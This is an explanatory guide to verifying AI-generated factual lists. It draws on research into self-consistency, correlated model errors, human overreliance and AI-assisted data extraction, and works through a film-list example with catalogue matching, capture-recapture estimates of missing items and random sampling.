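The simplest check is to ask the same question several times. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a common version: the model gives its most likely answer, then several more with some randomness added. If at least half of the later answers support the first, the program keeps it; otherwise, the model declines to answer. The idea is that a fact the model has learned will come up again, while a guess will vary.

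Asking a model the same question several times works well for detecting invented references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten small and mid-sized models for literature, three times for each prompt. Titles that a model gave in only one of the three attempts matched a catalogue record 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles it gave at least twice. Likewise, titles given by only one model matched 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for those given by two models and 95.6% for those given by three or more.

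These figures exaggerate the benefit somewhat. Naser's main analysis counted a reference as hallucinated unless it closely matched a record, and 58% of the "hallucinated" references were near matches. A model with web search judged 71 of 75 near matches to be real, along with 8 of 75 other "hallucinated" references. A slightly wrong title for a real paper would probably appear in only one answer, so agreement partly selects for exact titles as well as for real papers.

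Requiring models to agree also shortens the list. Most pairs of models in Naser's test had only 15% to 25% of their combined titles in common. The works they named correctly were cited far more than is typical in their fields, so requiring agreement probably removes obscure works first. As with Chain-of-Verification, precision improves but recall falls.

Repetition was much less informative on difficult science questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a university course put four-option questions to models in the GPT-4.1 family 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. That was only slightly better than the 52% error rate of its majority answers across all cases. Strong agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, where the error rate fell from 48% across all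 cases to 36% when agreement was strong.

The number of possible wrong answers probably explains much of the contrast with Naser's results. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a model can choose the same plausible wrong option in nearly all its attempts. Even random errors often coincide when there are only three wrong options, but a model can invent a book title in countless ways. Ding's other results fit this explanation. For every model and prompt, agreement was a better guide to correctness on mathematics problems with answers from 0 to 999 than on the four-option questions.

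For a film list, comparing repeated answers should therefore work best for exposing invented titles. It should also expose many guessed runtimes, unless the model guesses 90 minutes each time. It is likely to be weaker on release years, where only two or three values are plausible, and weakest on yes/no questions about whether a film belongs in the list.

### What a second model's agreement is worth

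Using a different model to check a list gives only a partly independent check, because models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

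*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap in models' errors. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

Using a model from another company to check a list seems to help only a little. In the main comparison by Kim and colleagues, after accounting for accuracy, the errors of two models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often than those of two models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging other models' answers were about as correlated between companies as within them.

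In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) combined 25 answers from each of five models and tried five ways of weighing the votes. None consistently beat a single answer. These were yes/no questions, on which two wrong answers always match, so errors are hard to find through disagreement. But the researchers also tested mathematics problems with open answers, and on 53% of the problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer.

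*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, reports that on reasoning problems, choosing the answer that most models agree on can work better than using a process reward model, which is trained to grade the steps of a solution. The paper's formula predicts that this depends mainly on how little the models' errors overlap. A second model may therefore help even if it isn't fully independent.

How much a second model adds depends on whether the two models fail on the same cells and whether they then give the same wrong value. Suppose each model gets 80% of a column right. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of the cells. If both have trouble with the same obscure films, both might be wrong on 15%. The table shows how often a value is right when both models give it.

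| Chance that two wrong values match | Both wrong on 4% of cells | Both wrong on 15% of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 33% | 98.0% | 93.8% |
| 60% | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| 87% | 94.8% | 85.2% |

In the worst case shown, agreement between the models raises the chance that a value is right from 80% to only 85%. The rates of 60% and 87% come from multiple-choice questions. Wrong runtimes would presumably match less often if both models were guessing, but they would nearly always match if both had learned the same wrong figure. Agreement is therefore better evidence that a film exists than that its runtime is correct.

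Asking a second model to grade the first one's list has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge approves wrong answers it would also have given, which makes less accurate models look better than they are. It also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong.

Models that search the web rely less on memory, but if two agents take a runtime from the same page, their agreement only confirms that they copied it correctly. A second lookup is a stronger check when its source did not get the figure from the first source.

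## People who check what a model found

A person can also check a model's list, but people shown the results may not check them. In an experiment on choosing cars, participants accepted every wrong answer a model gave them on the hardest question. In a study of health research, people who verified a model's work against the original articles made slightly fewer errors than teams who worked without a model.

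### Choosing between two cars

For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) recruited 90 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $4 each. The participants imagined running a delivery service in a city and chose between two SUVs five times. The better SUV had more cargo space, with the rear seats folded down, for its length. Each choice therefore depended on four figures, as in a table with a row for each SUV and two attributes, cargo space and length.

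One group used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, and the other asked GPT-3.5, which answered from memory and gave no links. The experiment took place in spring 2023, so the model is long out of date.

The last pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers chose it because GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up. This was a real figure for the wrong configuration, and it reversed the comparison.

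| | GPT-3.5 | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Right choices, first four pairs | 95% | 92% |
| Right choices, last pair | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Of the 51 people who used GPT-3.5, 27 got a wrong answer about the last pair. All 27 chose the wrong vehicle, and none asked again about a particular car or measurement. Researchers call this *overreliance*, which means following advice even when it is wrong. The participants probably didn't notice the errors, because they rated the model's results as reliable as the other group rated the search engine's. The other 24 got right answers and chose correctly, so people were exactly as accurate as the model on this question.

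Whether someone got a wrong answer depended partly on how they asked. Among people who sent a single query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the task, while those who got a right answer had tended to rephrase it. Eleven people sent four or more queries, and all eleven got right answers from the model. They sent enough queries to ask for each measurement separately, which may have helped, as it did with the area of Maricopa County.

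The published statistics fit 27 of 29 people in the search group choosing correctly, so ten of the 90 participants seem to be missing from the analysis. If they gave up on the slower search engine, the people who stayed may have been unusually patient. But even if all ten had used the search engine and chosen wrongly, 69% of that group would have been right, far more than 47%.

People in the experiment had no source to open, so they could check an answer only by asking the model again. They also had little reason to check, because they earned nothing extra for a right choice. Spatharioti and colleagues concede that some participants may have thought their job was to pass on the tool's answer. Someone spending their own money on a car would presumably be more careful.

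### Marking doubtful figures in colour

In a second experiment, 120 people made three such choices with GPT-3, an even older model. The researchers used it because, unlike GPT-3.5, it gave a probability for each number it wrote. One group saw a red background behind every number with a probability of 50% or less. Another group saw the same red backgrounds and green ones behind the other numbers, and a third saw plain text.

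On the last choice, where the model's first answer was often wrong, only 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those with red marking and 58% of those with both colours. The marking worked mainly by getting people to ask again. Among people whose first query compared the two vehicles directly, the 31 with coloured figures sent 15 meaningful follow-up queries on that choice. Only 2 of the 19 with plain text followed up at all on the last two choices. Still, at least half of those with coloured figures did not ask again.

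The experiment makes colour marking look more useful than it would normally be. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last choice, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. They also made sure that the errors had a low probability. In ordinary use, a model can repeat its mistake, and if Guo and Li are right, it gives some falsehoods the same confidence as facts. The results therefore show how people respond to good warnings, but not whether a model can provide them.

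Less carefully arranged warnings did not help in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could open links and search the web. Some saw doubtful words highlighted, others a score for each step of the reasoning, others one score for the whole answer, and others no warning.

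Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them search the web and open links less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues think this may be because the questions were difficult. Another likely reason is that the researchers did not select answers with good warnings, because they wanted to reflect how overconfident models are.

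Colour marking may also work better for the cells of a table than for prose. A word in a sentence can have a low probability simply because the sentence could be phrased in many ways, which is not a problem for a value such as a car's length. But people may take an unmarked cell as confirmed, and the model's confident errors would be in unmarked cells.

### Whether people open the sources

Unlike the model in the car experiment, most chatbots with search now give links, but few people seem to use them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students ask nine chatbots questions and judge the accuracy of the answers. The students could choose whether to look at the references. Rates of clicking on references and hovering over them were below 25% for every chatbot, and were highest for ChatGPT, at about 12% for clicking and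 22% for hovering. Yet the students' average satisfaction with most of the chatbots was above 4 out of 5.

This preliminary study had very few participants and used the chatbots of July 2025. Students might also have been able to judge the answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, without a source.

Studies with larger samples also suggest that clicking is uncommon, although they measure it differently. The Decoder reports that the Pew Research Center followed 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source link in Google's AI summary in 1% of the searches that produced a summary. Many of those summaries would not have been worth checking. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey by the polling firm Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.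 People may overstate how often they do.

Links can affect people who never open them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding sources to a model's answers made people more confident in their own responses. A list with a link in every row may therefore seem to need less checking, even if nobody has compared the cells with the linked pages.

Showing the evidence beside each claim means readers don't have to click through to a source, but it may not make them rely less on the model's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that does this for questions about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the tool, but relied on its answers about as much as before. The researchers suggest that participants had too little time to both learn the tool and revise their text.

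Experts who know about the problem don't always check. Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, and 39 of 94 authors said they paste in ready-made references without checking them. Among 75 who used AI, 31 said they came across invented references often or very often, yet 13 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a false one. The survey was small, but it helps explain how so many false references got into print.

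### Extracting data for systematic reviews

Checking is a normal part of a *systematic review*, which gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether nerve blocks relieve pain after heart surgery. In a step called *data extraction*, the reviewers fill in a table with a row for each study and columns for attributes such as the number of patients, their average age and the results. The reviewers have already chosen the studies, so a model that helps at this stage can get cells wrong but can't invent or omit studies.

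*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data from articles in six reviews that were already under way, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items. In the usual method, one person extracted the data and another verified it. In the other, Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. The researchers used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old.

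The table combines their main results with details from Gartlehner's (2025) slides, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*. A major error is one that could lead to a false conclusion if nobody corrects it.

| | Claude and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
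| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The two methods were about equally accurate, and using Claude saved 41 minutes per study, about a third of the time. In the review on nerve blocks, however, the median time was 85 minutes with Claude and 60 without. Gartlehner and colleagues also say that times were hard to record consistently.

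Fabricated data remained in about 75 items after verification, even though the person checking them had the article. The teams without Claude had about 47 such items, so people also entered data that the articles did not contain.

Gartlehner and colleagues report a precision of 99.2% for the method with Claude, but their figures imply that about 4% of the filled cells were wrong. The figures are consistent only if the study counted most wrong values as failures to find the right one, which lowers recall instead of precision.

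Missed data was the most common error in both methods, and it is hard to spot because articles often omit information. The published figures imply that the articles lacked the information for about one item in five. If the teams left every missed item blank, roughly a fifth of their blanks should have contained a value. Someone checking such a table therefore needs to look up the blanks as well as the values.

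In an earlier test, Claude worked alone on ten drug trials and got 96.3% of 160 items right, compared with the 91.0% it later got with a person's help. The earlier score was probably higher because the trials were well reported and the researchers had refined their instructions for just 16 attributes. Gartlehner (2024) reports, in an earlier version of the slides, that a second run four weeks later had a similar number of errors, all but one in different places, so comparing the two runs would have exposed nearly all the errors.

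A smaller trial gave similar results with another model. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports that two medical researchers worked 27% faster with the model's help and were 85% accurate, compared with 80% without it. With only two people, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. The researchers found the model useful for locating the right passage in an article, which may explain much of the time saved.

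### How the researchers settled the right answers

Scoring the two methods required a list of right answers, which people usually make by extracting the data themselves. But in the earlier test, Claude's answers exposed 21 minor errors in the 160 items that people had extracted, such as a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 11.1. Gartlehner therefore calls human extraction an imperfect standard.

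In the main study, adjudicators compared the two teams' tables without knowing which team had used Claude. They ignored differences in wording and found that the tables agreed on 77.2% of the items. Where the tables disagreed, an adjudicator opened the article, decided which team was wrong and rated how serious the error was. A second adjudicator reviewed all the disagreements, and a third settled any cases where the first two differed. If the people's version was wrong, the adjudicators corrected the reference answer.

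Sometimes the teams disagreed even though neither was wrong, because the instructions were vague. For example, one team recorded results for all the patients assigned to a treatment, and the other only for those who followed the treatment plan. The tables disagreed on 22.8% of the items, but the two teams' error rates add up to only 20.0%, so the teams must have disagreed on at least 2.8% of all items without either being wrong.

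This method can miss an error that both teams make, because the adjudicators went to the articles to settle disagreements. If the teams' errors were independent, shared errors would affect at most about 1% of the items, but a confusing table in an article could mislead both teams.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a similar planned study that will have the same gap, because nobody will check the items that both teams agree on. The study will compare the two methods on 100 trials, using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, and will also test whether Claude can find and correct its own errors. The researchers have not yet published results.

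### Why the two experiments came out differently

The 47% in the car experiment and the 91.0% in the reviews are not comparable, because the first is for a single question that the researchers chose because the model tended to get it wrong, while the second is an average over thousands of items. Over all five choices, people using GPT-3.5 were right about 86% of the time, compared with 92% for those using the search engine. If only one choice in 20 had been as hard as the last one, the two groups would have been about equally accurate, and the group using the model would still have needed only half the time.

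The people checking Claude's work had the source article, so they could compare the patients' average age in the table with the figure in the article. The participants in the car experiment could only ask the same model again. Claude also took its figures from the article, while GPT-3.5 had to generate them from its training.

Verification was also someone's job, whereas nobody told the people choosing cars to check the model's figures, and nobody at the newspapers was assigned to check the summer reading list. Gartlehner's slides suggest that assigning the task helps even without AI. In earlier studies, error rates were 34–36% when one person extracted the data, 16–24% when another person verified it, and 14–16% when two people extracted it independently. These ranges come from different studies, so the exact gains are uncertain.

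The two experiments also counted errors differently. The car experiment counted a wrong length only if it led someone to choose the wrong vehicle. Gartlehner and colleagues counted every incorrect item but separated the major errors, which were fewer than a third of the total. Someone checking a film list could likewise separate a runtime that is one minute off from one that belongs to another film.

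Any of these differences could explain why people did well in one experiment and badly in the other. The participants, models and tasks also differed, so comparing the two studies can't establish which difference mattered most, or how good people are at catching a model's errors when they have the source. The published results for the reviews give only the combined accuracy of Claude and the person, so they don't separate how accurate Claude's extractions were from how well the person checked them.

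To separate these causes, researchers would have to give people the same table with the same errors, and randomly assign who gets the sources and who has to verify each cell. The 12 students in Ouyang and Narechania's study had links and were told to judge accuracy, but they still opened few sources. This suggests that a general request to judge an answer is not enough to make people check sources, though the sample is too small to be sure.

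### Guidance for systematic reviews

Cochrane, an international organization that publishes reviews of health research, requires two people to independently extract data on outcomes and strongly recommends the same for other data. Gartlehner and colleagues compared Claude with a less demanding method, in which the second person only checked the first one's work. Their results therefore don't show that a model and one person can match Cochrane's standard for outcomes.

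Cochrane and three other organizations that set standards for reviews published a joint position on AI (Flemyng et al., 2025). Under it, authors who use AI are still accountable for a review's content, methods and findings, so they are responsible for any figure the model fabricates. Cochrane says authors must also report their use of AI openly and make sure that it does not make the review less rigorous.

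Cochrane is still gathering evidence on particular AI tools. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* reports that Cochrane chose two of 48 candidates for a trial, without endorsing either, and issued guidance in March 2026 on using AI at each stage of a review.

In the slides, Gartlehner advises reviewers to define each attribute exactly, for example by asking for the average age in each treatment group to one decimal place. Gartlehner also advises telling the model to write "not reported" if it can't find a value, which gives it an alternative to guessing.

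A table needs more checking when its errors could do more harm. According to slides from 2026 on the US National Academies website, reviewers should decide how accurate a tool must be by considering the possible harm from errors and how closely people will supervise it. A wrong dose in a medical review could harm patients, so every figure is worth checking. For a film list compiled for fun, checking a sample of the rows may be enough.

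## Checking a film list, step by step

Suppose someone asks a search agent for every feature film about chess, with its year, director and runtime, and gets back a table of about 80 films. (The films mentioned are real, but the request and counts are illustrative.) The user should settle which films belong before checking any runtimes. That way, they don't spend time checking films they later remove, and they can check any missing films they find along with the rest.

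### Definitions before the request

"About chess" is too vague a criterion. In *The Seventh Seal* a knight plays chess with Death, but few people would call it a chess film. *The Queen's Gambit* is a television series, and *Chess Fever*, a Soviet comedy from 1925, is a short. Suppose the user includes only acted films of at least 60 minutes in which a main character plays or teaches competitive chess. That rule excludes all three, as well as documentaries about Bobby Fischer.

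The request also has to specify which release counts. *Pawn Sacrifice*, for example, played at a festival in 2014 and opened in American cinemas in 2015. It helps to choose the same rule as the database used for checking. IMDb dates a film by its first public screening.

For runtime, the user has to choose which cut of the film to use. *Cinema Paradiso* ran 173 minutes at a festival, 155 in its first Italian release and 124 after a poor box office led to a shorter version, according to IMDb's history of the film, which superboy97 (2022) quotes in the TMDB forum thread *Cinema Paradiso*. If the user chooses the first version to play in ordinary cinemas, the runtime is 155 minutes. The year would then come from the festival screening and the runtime from a different version, which is harmless if the column headings make it clear.

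The request also needs an as-of date, such as December 1, 2026, so that films released later don't count as missing. It also helps to record the date of the database lookup, because entries change. IMDb, for example, moved *Heathers* from 1988 to 1989.

### Asking for the list twice

The user should include these rules in the request and ask for each film's original title, which makes the film easier to find in a catalogue. The user should also ask for a link beside every year, director and runtime, because a page that confirms the director may not give the runtime.

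The agent needs permission to leave a cell blank instead of guessing, and it should note whether the page had no figure or failed to load.

The user then makes the same request in a new conversation, where the agent can't see the first list. Using a different model and different starting points is better still. If the first search relied on English-language film sites, the second could start from chess magazines and national film archives. Comparing the two lists gives an estimate of how many films both missed.

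### Matching every title to a catalogue

IMDb gives each film an ID made up of "tt" and seven or eight digits. Wikidata has its own IDs, which begin with Q, and also stores the IMDb ID in a field called *IMDb ID (P345)*. A user who has matched a film in one catalogue can therefore usually find it in the other without searching by title again.

To match a row to a record, the user searches for the title and accepts a record only if the director is the same and the year differs by at most one. A one-year difference is allowed because the agent may have used the year of the cinema release instead of the festival screening. The user checks the exact year later, when comparing the attributes.

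If the catalogue has no such film, the row may be fabricated. But catalogues have gaps, so the user should try the original title and look through the director's other films before deleting the row. If the title and year agree but the director does not, the agent has probably mixed up two films. Some films share both title and year, such as the two films from 2025 called *Good Boy*. IMDb adds a Roman numeral to distinguish such films, according to the documentation of IMDbPY, a program for reading the site's data.

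Two rows that match the same number are duplicates, even if their titles differ. *Dangerous Moves* is the English title of *La Diagonale du fou*, and British cinemas showed *Searching for Bobby Fischer* as *Innocent Moves*. A real film can also fail to meet the user's definition, and the matched record will often show this.

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Rows returned | 85 | 78 |
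| No such film | 2 | 1 |
| Real, but does not belong | 2 | 1 |
| Duplicate | 1 | 1 |
| Films left | 80 | 75 |

Of these films, 60 are on both lists, so the two searches together found 95.

An agent can supply the catalogue numbers itself, which saves time, but the user still has to open each record and compare it with the row. A made-up IMDb number may well belong to another film, just as a made-up DOI can lead to a real article.

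### The *Encanto* sequel that does not exist

A link is not enough to show that a film exists. In December 2024, people who searched Google for a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* saw an AI summary describing *Encanto 2: A New Generation*, in which an older Mirabel leads the family with her grandson José (Willison, *Google search hallucinates Encanto 2*). The summary named the directors and gave a release date of August 25, 2024. The title, plot and date came from Idea Wiki, where fans write up films they would like to see.

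There is still no *Encanto 2*. *Is Encanto 2 Happening?* (Scott, October 2026) reported that Yvett Merino, a producer of the original and now a Disney executive, answered "No" when asked about progress on a sequel.

Checking the cells against the linked fan page would not have exposed the error, because the page gave the same date. The directors named in the summary, Byron Howard and Jared Bush, would also have looked right, because they directed the first *Encanto*. The only visible warning was that the summary described the film as "scheduled" for a date four months in the past.

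Willison accepts that this was not a classic hallucination, because the model summarized text that the search system had given it. He blames the larger system, which he thinks should have allowed for unreliable pages when people search for sequels that do not exist. Checking a list therefore involves looking at what kind of page a link opens as well as what is on it. PC Gamer reports a similar case, in which the claim in Google's summary that the author Chuck Wendig had a cat came from a blog post where he had joked about having one.

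Matching the titles to a catalogue would have caught the sequel, provided the user also looked for evidence of a release. IMDb lists films that are still in development, so a record alone does not prove that a film has been released. For recent titles, the record should show a screening that has already taken place.

### How many films both searches missed

The second search found 60 of the 80 films on the first list, or 75%. If it found 75% of all chess films, its own 75 films must be three quarters of the total, which makes 100:

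total ≈ (films in first list × films in second list) / films in both = 80 × 75 / 60 = 100.

The two searches together found 95, so about five are missing. Biologists have long estimated fish and waterfowl populations this way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up again in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012) apply the method to literature searches in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, and are surprised that people do not routinely estimate what they have missed.

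The simple formula gives no idea of how far off it may be. Webster and Kemp derive a more exact average for the number of missing items. With A and B for the sizes of the two lists and C for the number in both, it is

(A − C + 1)(B − C + 1) / (C − 2) = 21 × 16 / 58 ≈ 5.8,

with a standard deviation of about 3.2. They derived this for searches that stop after a fixed number of finds, but show that searches for every item give nearly the same result when the numbers are large. So "about six, give or take three" is a better answer than five. Under the same assumptions, there is only about a 1% chance that the 95 films are the complete list.

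The difference matters more for short lists. If two searches found 16 and 15 films with 12 in common, the simple formula would give an estimate of one missing film, while the more exact one would give two, with a standard deviation of about two.

The matching has to come before this estimate because Webster and Kemp assume that every item found is correct. False entries rarely appear on both lists, so they raise the estimate. Using the raw lists of 85 and 78 rows would have given an estimate of about 110 films.

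A more serious problem is that the method assumes all films are equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 125 chess films. Both searches always find the 50 famous ones. Of the 75 obscure ones, the first search finds 30 and the second 25, with 10 in common by chance. The lists then have 80 and 75 films with 60 in common, exactly as before, but 30 films are missing instead of five. Other mixtures of famous and obscure films produce the same three counts:

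| Films both searches always find | Harder films | True total | Missing from the combined 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| 40 | 70 | 110 | 15 |
| 50 | 75 | 125 | 30 |
| 55 | 100 | 155 | 60 |

The formula gives 100 in every case. The large overlap in famous films makes the searches look more thorough than they are. Films that neither search could find, such as those no one has written about in a language the agents searched, do not affect the three counts.

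Two searches that use similar models are likely to share blind spots, and models from different companies can share them too. Kim and colleagues compared a Google model with one from the company Writer, which has no publicly stated connection to it. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Two agents can also use the same search engine, which would rank the same famous films first for both.

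Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they count cases of a disease from two registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the ones who report it elsewhere, so a case in one register is more likely to be in the other. This makes the estimated total too low. With films, the estimate will be too high if one search covers only English-language films and the other mainly Russian ones, because the overlap will be small.

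The French review strongly recommends using at least three sources, although it found only one study that did. For the film list, the third source could be a chess magazine article that names 20 films meeting the definition. If only 15 of them are among the 95, the combined list seems to cover about 75% of chess films, and the total would be nearer 127 than 100. Twenty films are too few for a precise figure, and a magazine, too, may favour famous films. But five missing films out of 20 would still be good evidence that the first estimate was too low. The user can add those five and search again where the article's author found them.

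### What the database fields record

Once the user has a final list of films, the next step is to compare its years and runtimes with a database. It is important to know what each field means.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| IMDb, year | first public screening, including festivals |
| IMDb, runtime | one or more lengths, sometimes for particular countries |
| IMDb, film length | length of the film strip in metres |
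| TMDB, primary release date | first cinema release; failing that, a premiere; failing that, any other release |
| Wikidata, publication date | when a work was first published or released |
| Wikidata, duration | running time, normally in minutes |

Wikidata's definition of *publication date (P577)* does not specify whether a festival screening counts as a release. A film can also have several publication dates. The Wikidata Query Service tutorial's *The structure of Wikidata* gives the first *Star Wars* film a publication date of May 25, 1977 in the United States, so the film could have other dates for other countries. A user who takes the first date returned for each film may get a mixture of festival, cinema and foreign release dates.

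TMDB tells contributors to enter January 1 for older films if they know only the year. A film dated January 1, 1975 may therefore have come out at any time that year, so this date should not be used to settle which of two screenings came first.

IMDb can show different viewers different runtimes for the same film. In *how to change title's displayed running time from alternate running time*, andylittle70 complained in February 2025 that the page for *Madonna of the Seven Moons*, a British film from 1945, showed 88 minutes instead of the original 110. An IMDb employee replied that the site was showing the American length because of the viewer's settings, and that it showed 110 in Britain. andylittle70 then found that a browser set to American English could show 88 minutes even when connected through Denmark.

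Two people can therefore see different runtimes on the same page, and so can an agent and the person checking its work. The data behind the page can list several runtimes, such as 118 minutes for the United States and 116 for Britain in an example from IMDbPY. The user should look for that list and pick the runtime that fits the rule about cuts.

Database fields are easy to misread. In another forum thread, *series incorrectly shown as film*, rsbrux reported that IMDb listed the 2024 series *Endangered Species* as a 90-minute film, and took the "270 m" under film length to be the correct total of 270 minutes. Another user explained that the "m" stands for metres. On standard 35 mm film, 270 metres last only about ten minutes. The number looked right because it happened to match the total for six 45-minute episodes. A catalogue can also be wrong about whether something is a film or a series,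 as rsbrux reported here.

### Comparing the runtimes

Small differences in runtime usually come from rounding. Under the U.S. National Archives' *Lifecycle Data Requirements Guide*, archivists round any running time over five minutes to the nearest minute. If another cataloguer drops the seconds instead, a film of 88 minutes and 40 seconds will be listed as 89 minutes in one catalogue and 88 in the other. A tolerance of one minute allows for this. Ko-WideSearch's 5% tolerance would be too wide, because it would accept a six-minute error on a two-hour film.

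For the 95 chess films, the comparison might come out like this:

| Agent's runtime | Films | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one minute of the database | 78 | rounding, if they differ at all | accept |
| About 4% shorter | 4 | European video speed | look for the cinema length |
| Any other difference | 7 | another cut or another film | compare the whole row with the film's page |
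| Blank | 6 | the agent found no figure | look it up |

A program can do this comparison. The Wikidata Query Service tutorial explains that the database stores each fact as a separate statement with an item, a property and a value, such as a film, its duration and 121 minutes. Because the matching has already given every film a catalogue number, one query can fetch the directors, dates and durations of all 95. The user then has to check only the 17 runtimes that differ, plus any mismatched years and directors. Automated checkers that search the web for each claim could go through these first, but someone still has to open the pages.

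### When two sites are one source

A runtime that matches the database is not confirmed if the agent took it from there, or from another site that copies the database.

For example, in *Runtime is not picked up correctly from IMDB*, a thread on the forum of the film-tracking site iCheckMovies, a user noticed that both sites listed the silent short *The Airship Destroyer* at 11 minutes, although it lasts just under seven. iCheckMovies takes its runtimes from IMDb, so a checker who consulted both would have found the same wrong figure twice. The user corrected the runtime on IMDb and updated the iCheckMovies page, which then showed 20 minutes, a false American runtime still in IMDb's data. The two sites now disagreed, even though both figures came from IMDb.

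Where a runtime came from matters more than how many sites repeat it. The user should look for a source likely to have timed the film itself, such as the distributor, a festival catalogue or an archive with a print. If the film is available, the length of the video settles the question, after allowing for differences in cut and playing speed. This much effort makes sense only for disputed runtimes and the most important ones.

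### How many rows to check

A list of 95 films is short enough to check completely. At two minutes a row, this takes a little over three hours, and checking only 60 rows would save 70 minutes. Checking every row is also the right choice for a longer list if people will rely on individual rows, as in a printed reference work, or if one error could do real harm.

For a list of 1,000 films used only for averages or trends, checking a random sample may be enough. Suppose the user checks 60 random rows and finds no errors. If 5% or more of the list were wrong, the chance that all 60 rows were right would be at most 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The user can therefore put the error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence.

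If a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of rows checked gives an approximate upper limit on the list's error rate, which is about 10% for 30 rows and 1% for 300. With a limit of 5%, a list of 1,000 rows could still contain nearly 50 wrong ones.

If one of the 60 rows is wrong, the limit rises to about 8%. The user should find out why it is wrong before doing anything else. If the runtime came from a site that lists television cuts, every other runtime from that site needs checking.

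Errors tend to cluster in certain rows, so three cells about one film are much weaker evidence than three cells about different films. The 60 rows contain 180 cells (a year, director and runtime for each film), but because of this clustering, dividing 3 by 180 doesn't justify putting the error rate for single cells below 1.7%.

The sample also has to be random. A spreadsheet can assign each row a random number, and the user can sort by that number and check the first 60. Picking rows from one part of the list is risky. Someone who checked only the last five books on the newspaper reading list would have found nothing wrong, although the other ten books did not exist.

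Even a random sample can miss a small group of bad rows. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 films are too recent for good information to be available, and the agent got all 20 wrong. A random sample of 60 would contain none of them about three times in ten. The user should therefore also check some rows from the groups where errors are most likely: obscure films, recent films and films that share a title with another. The user should still judge the whole list by the random sample alone, because the extra rows are harder than the rest and would make the list look worse than it is. If several extra rows from one group are wrong, the user can check that whole group.
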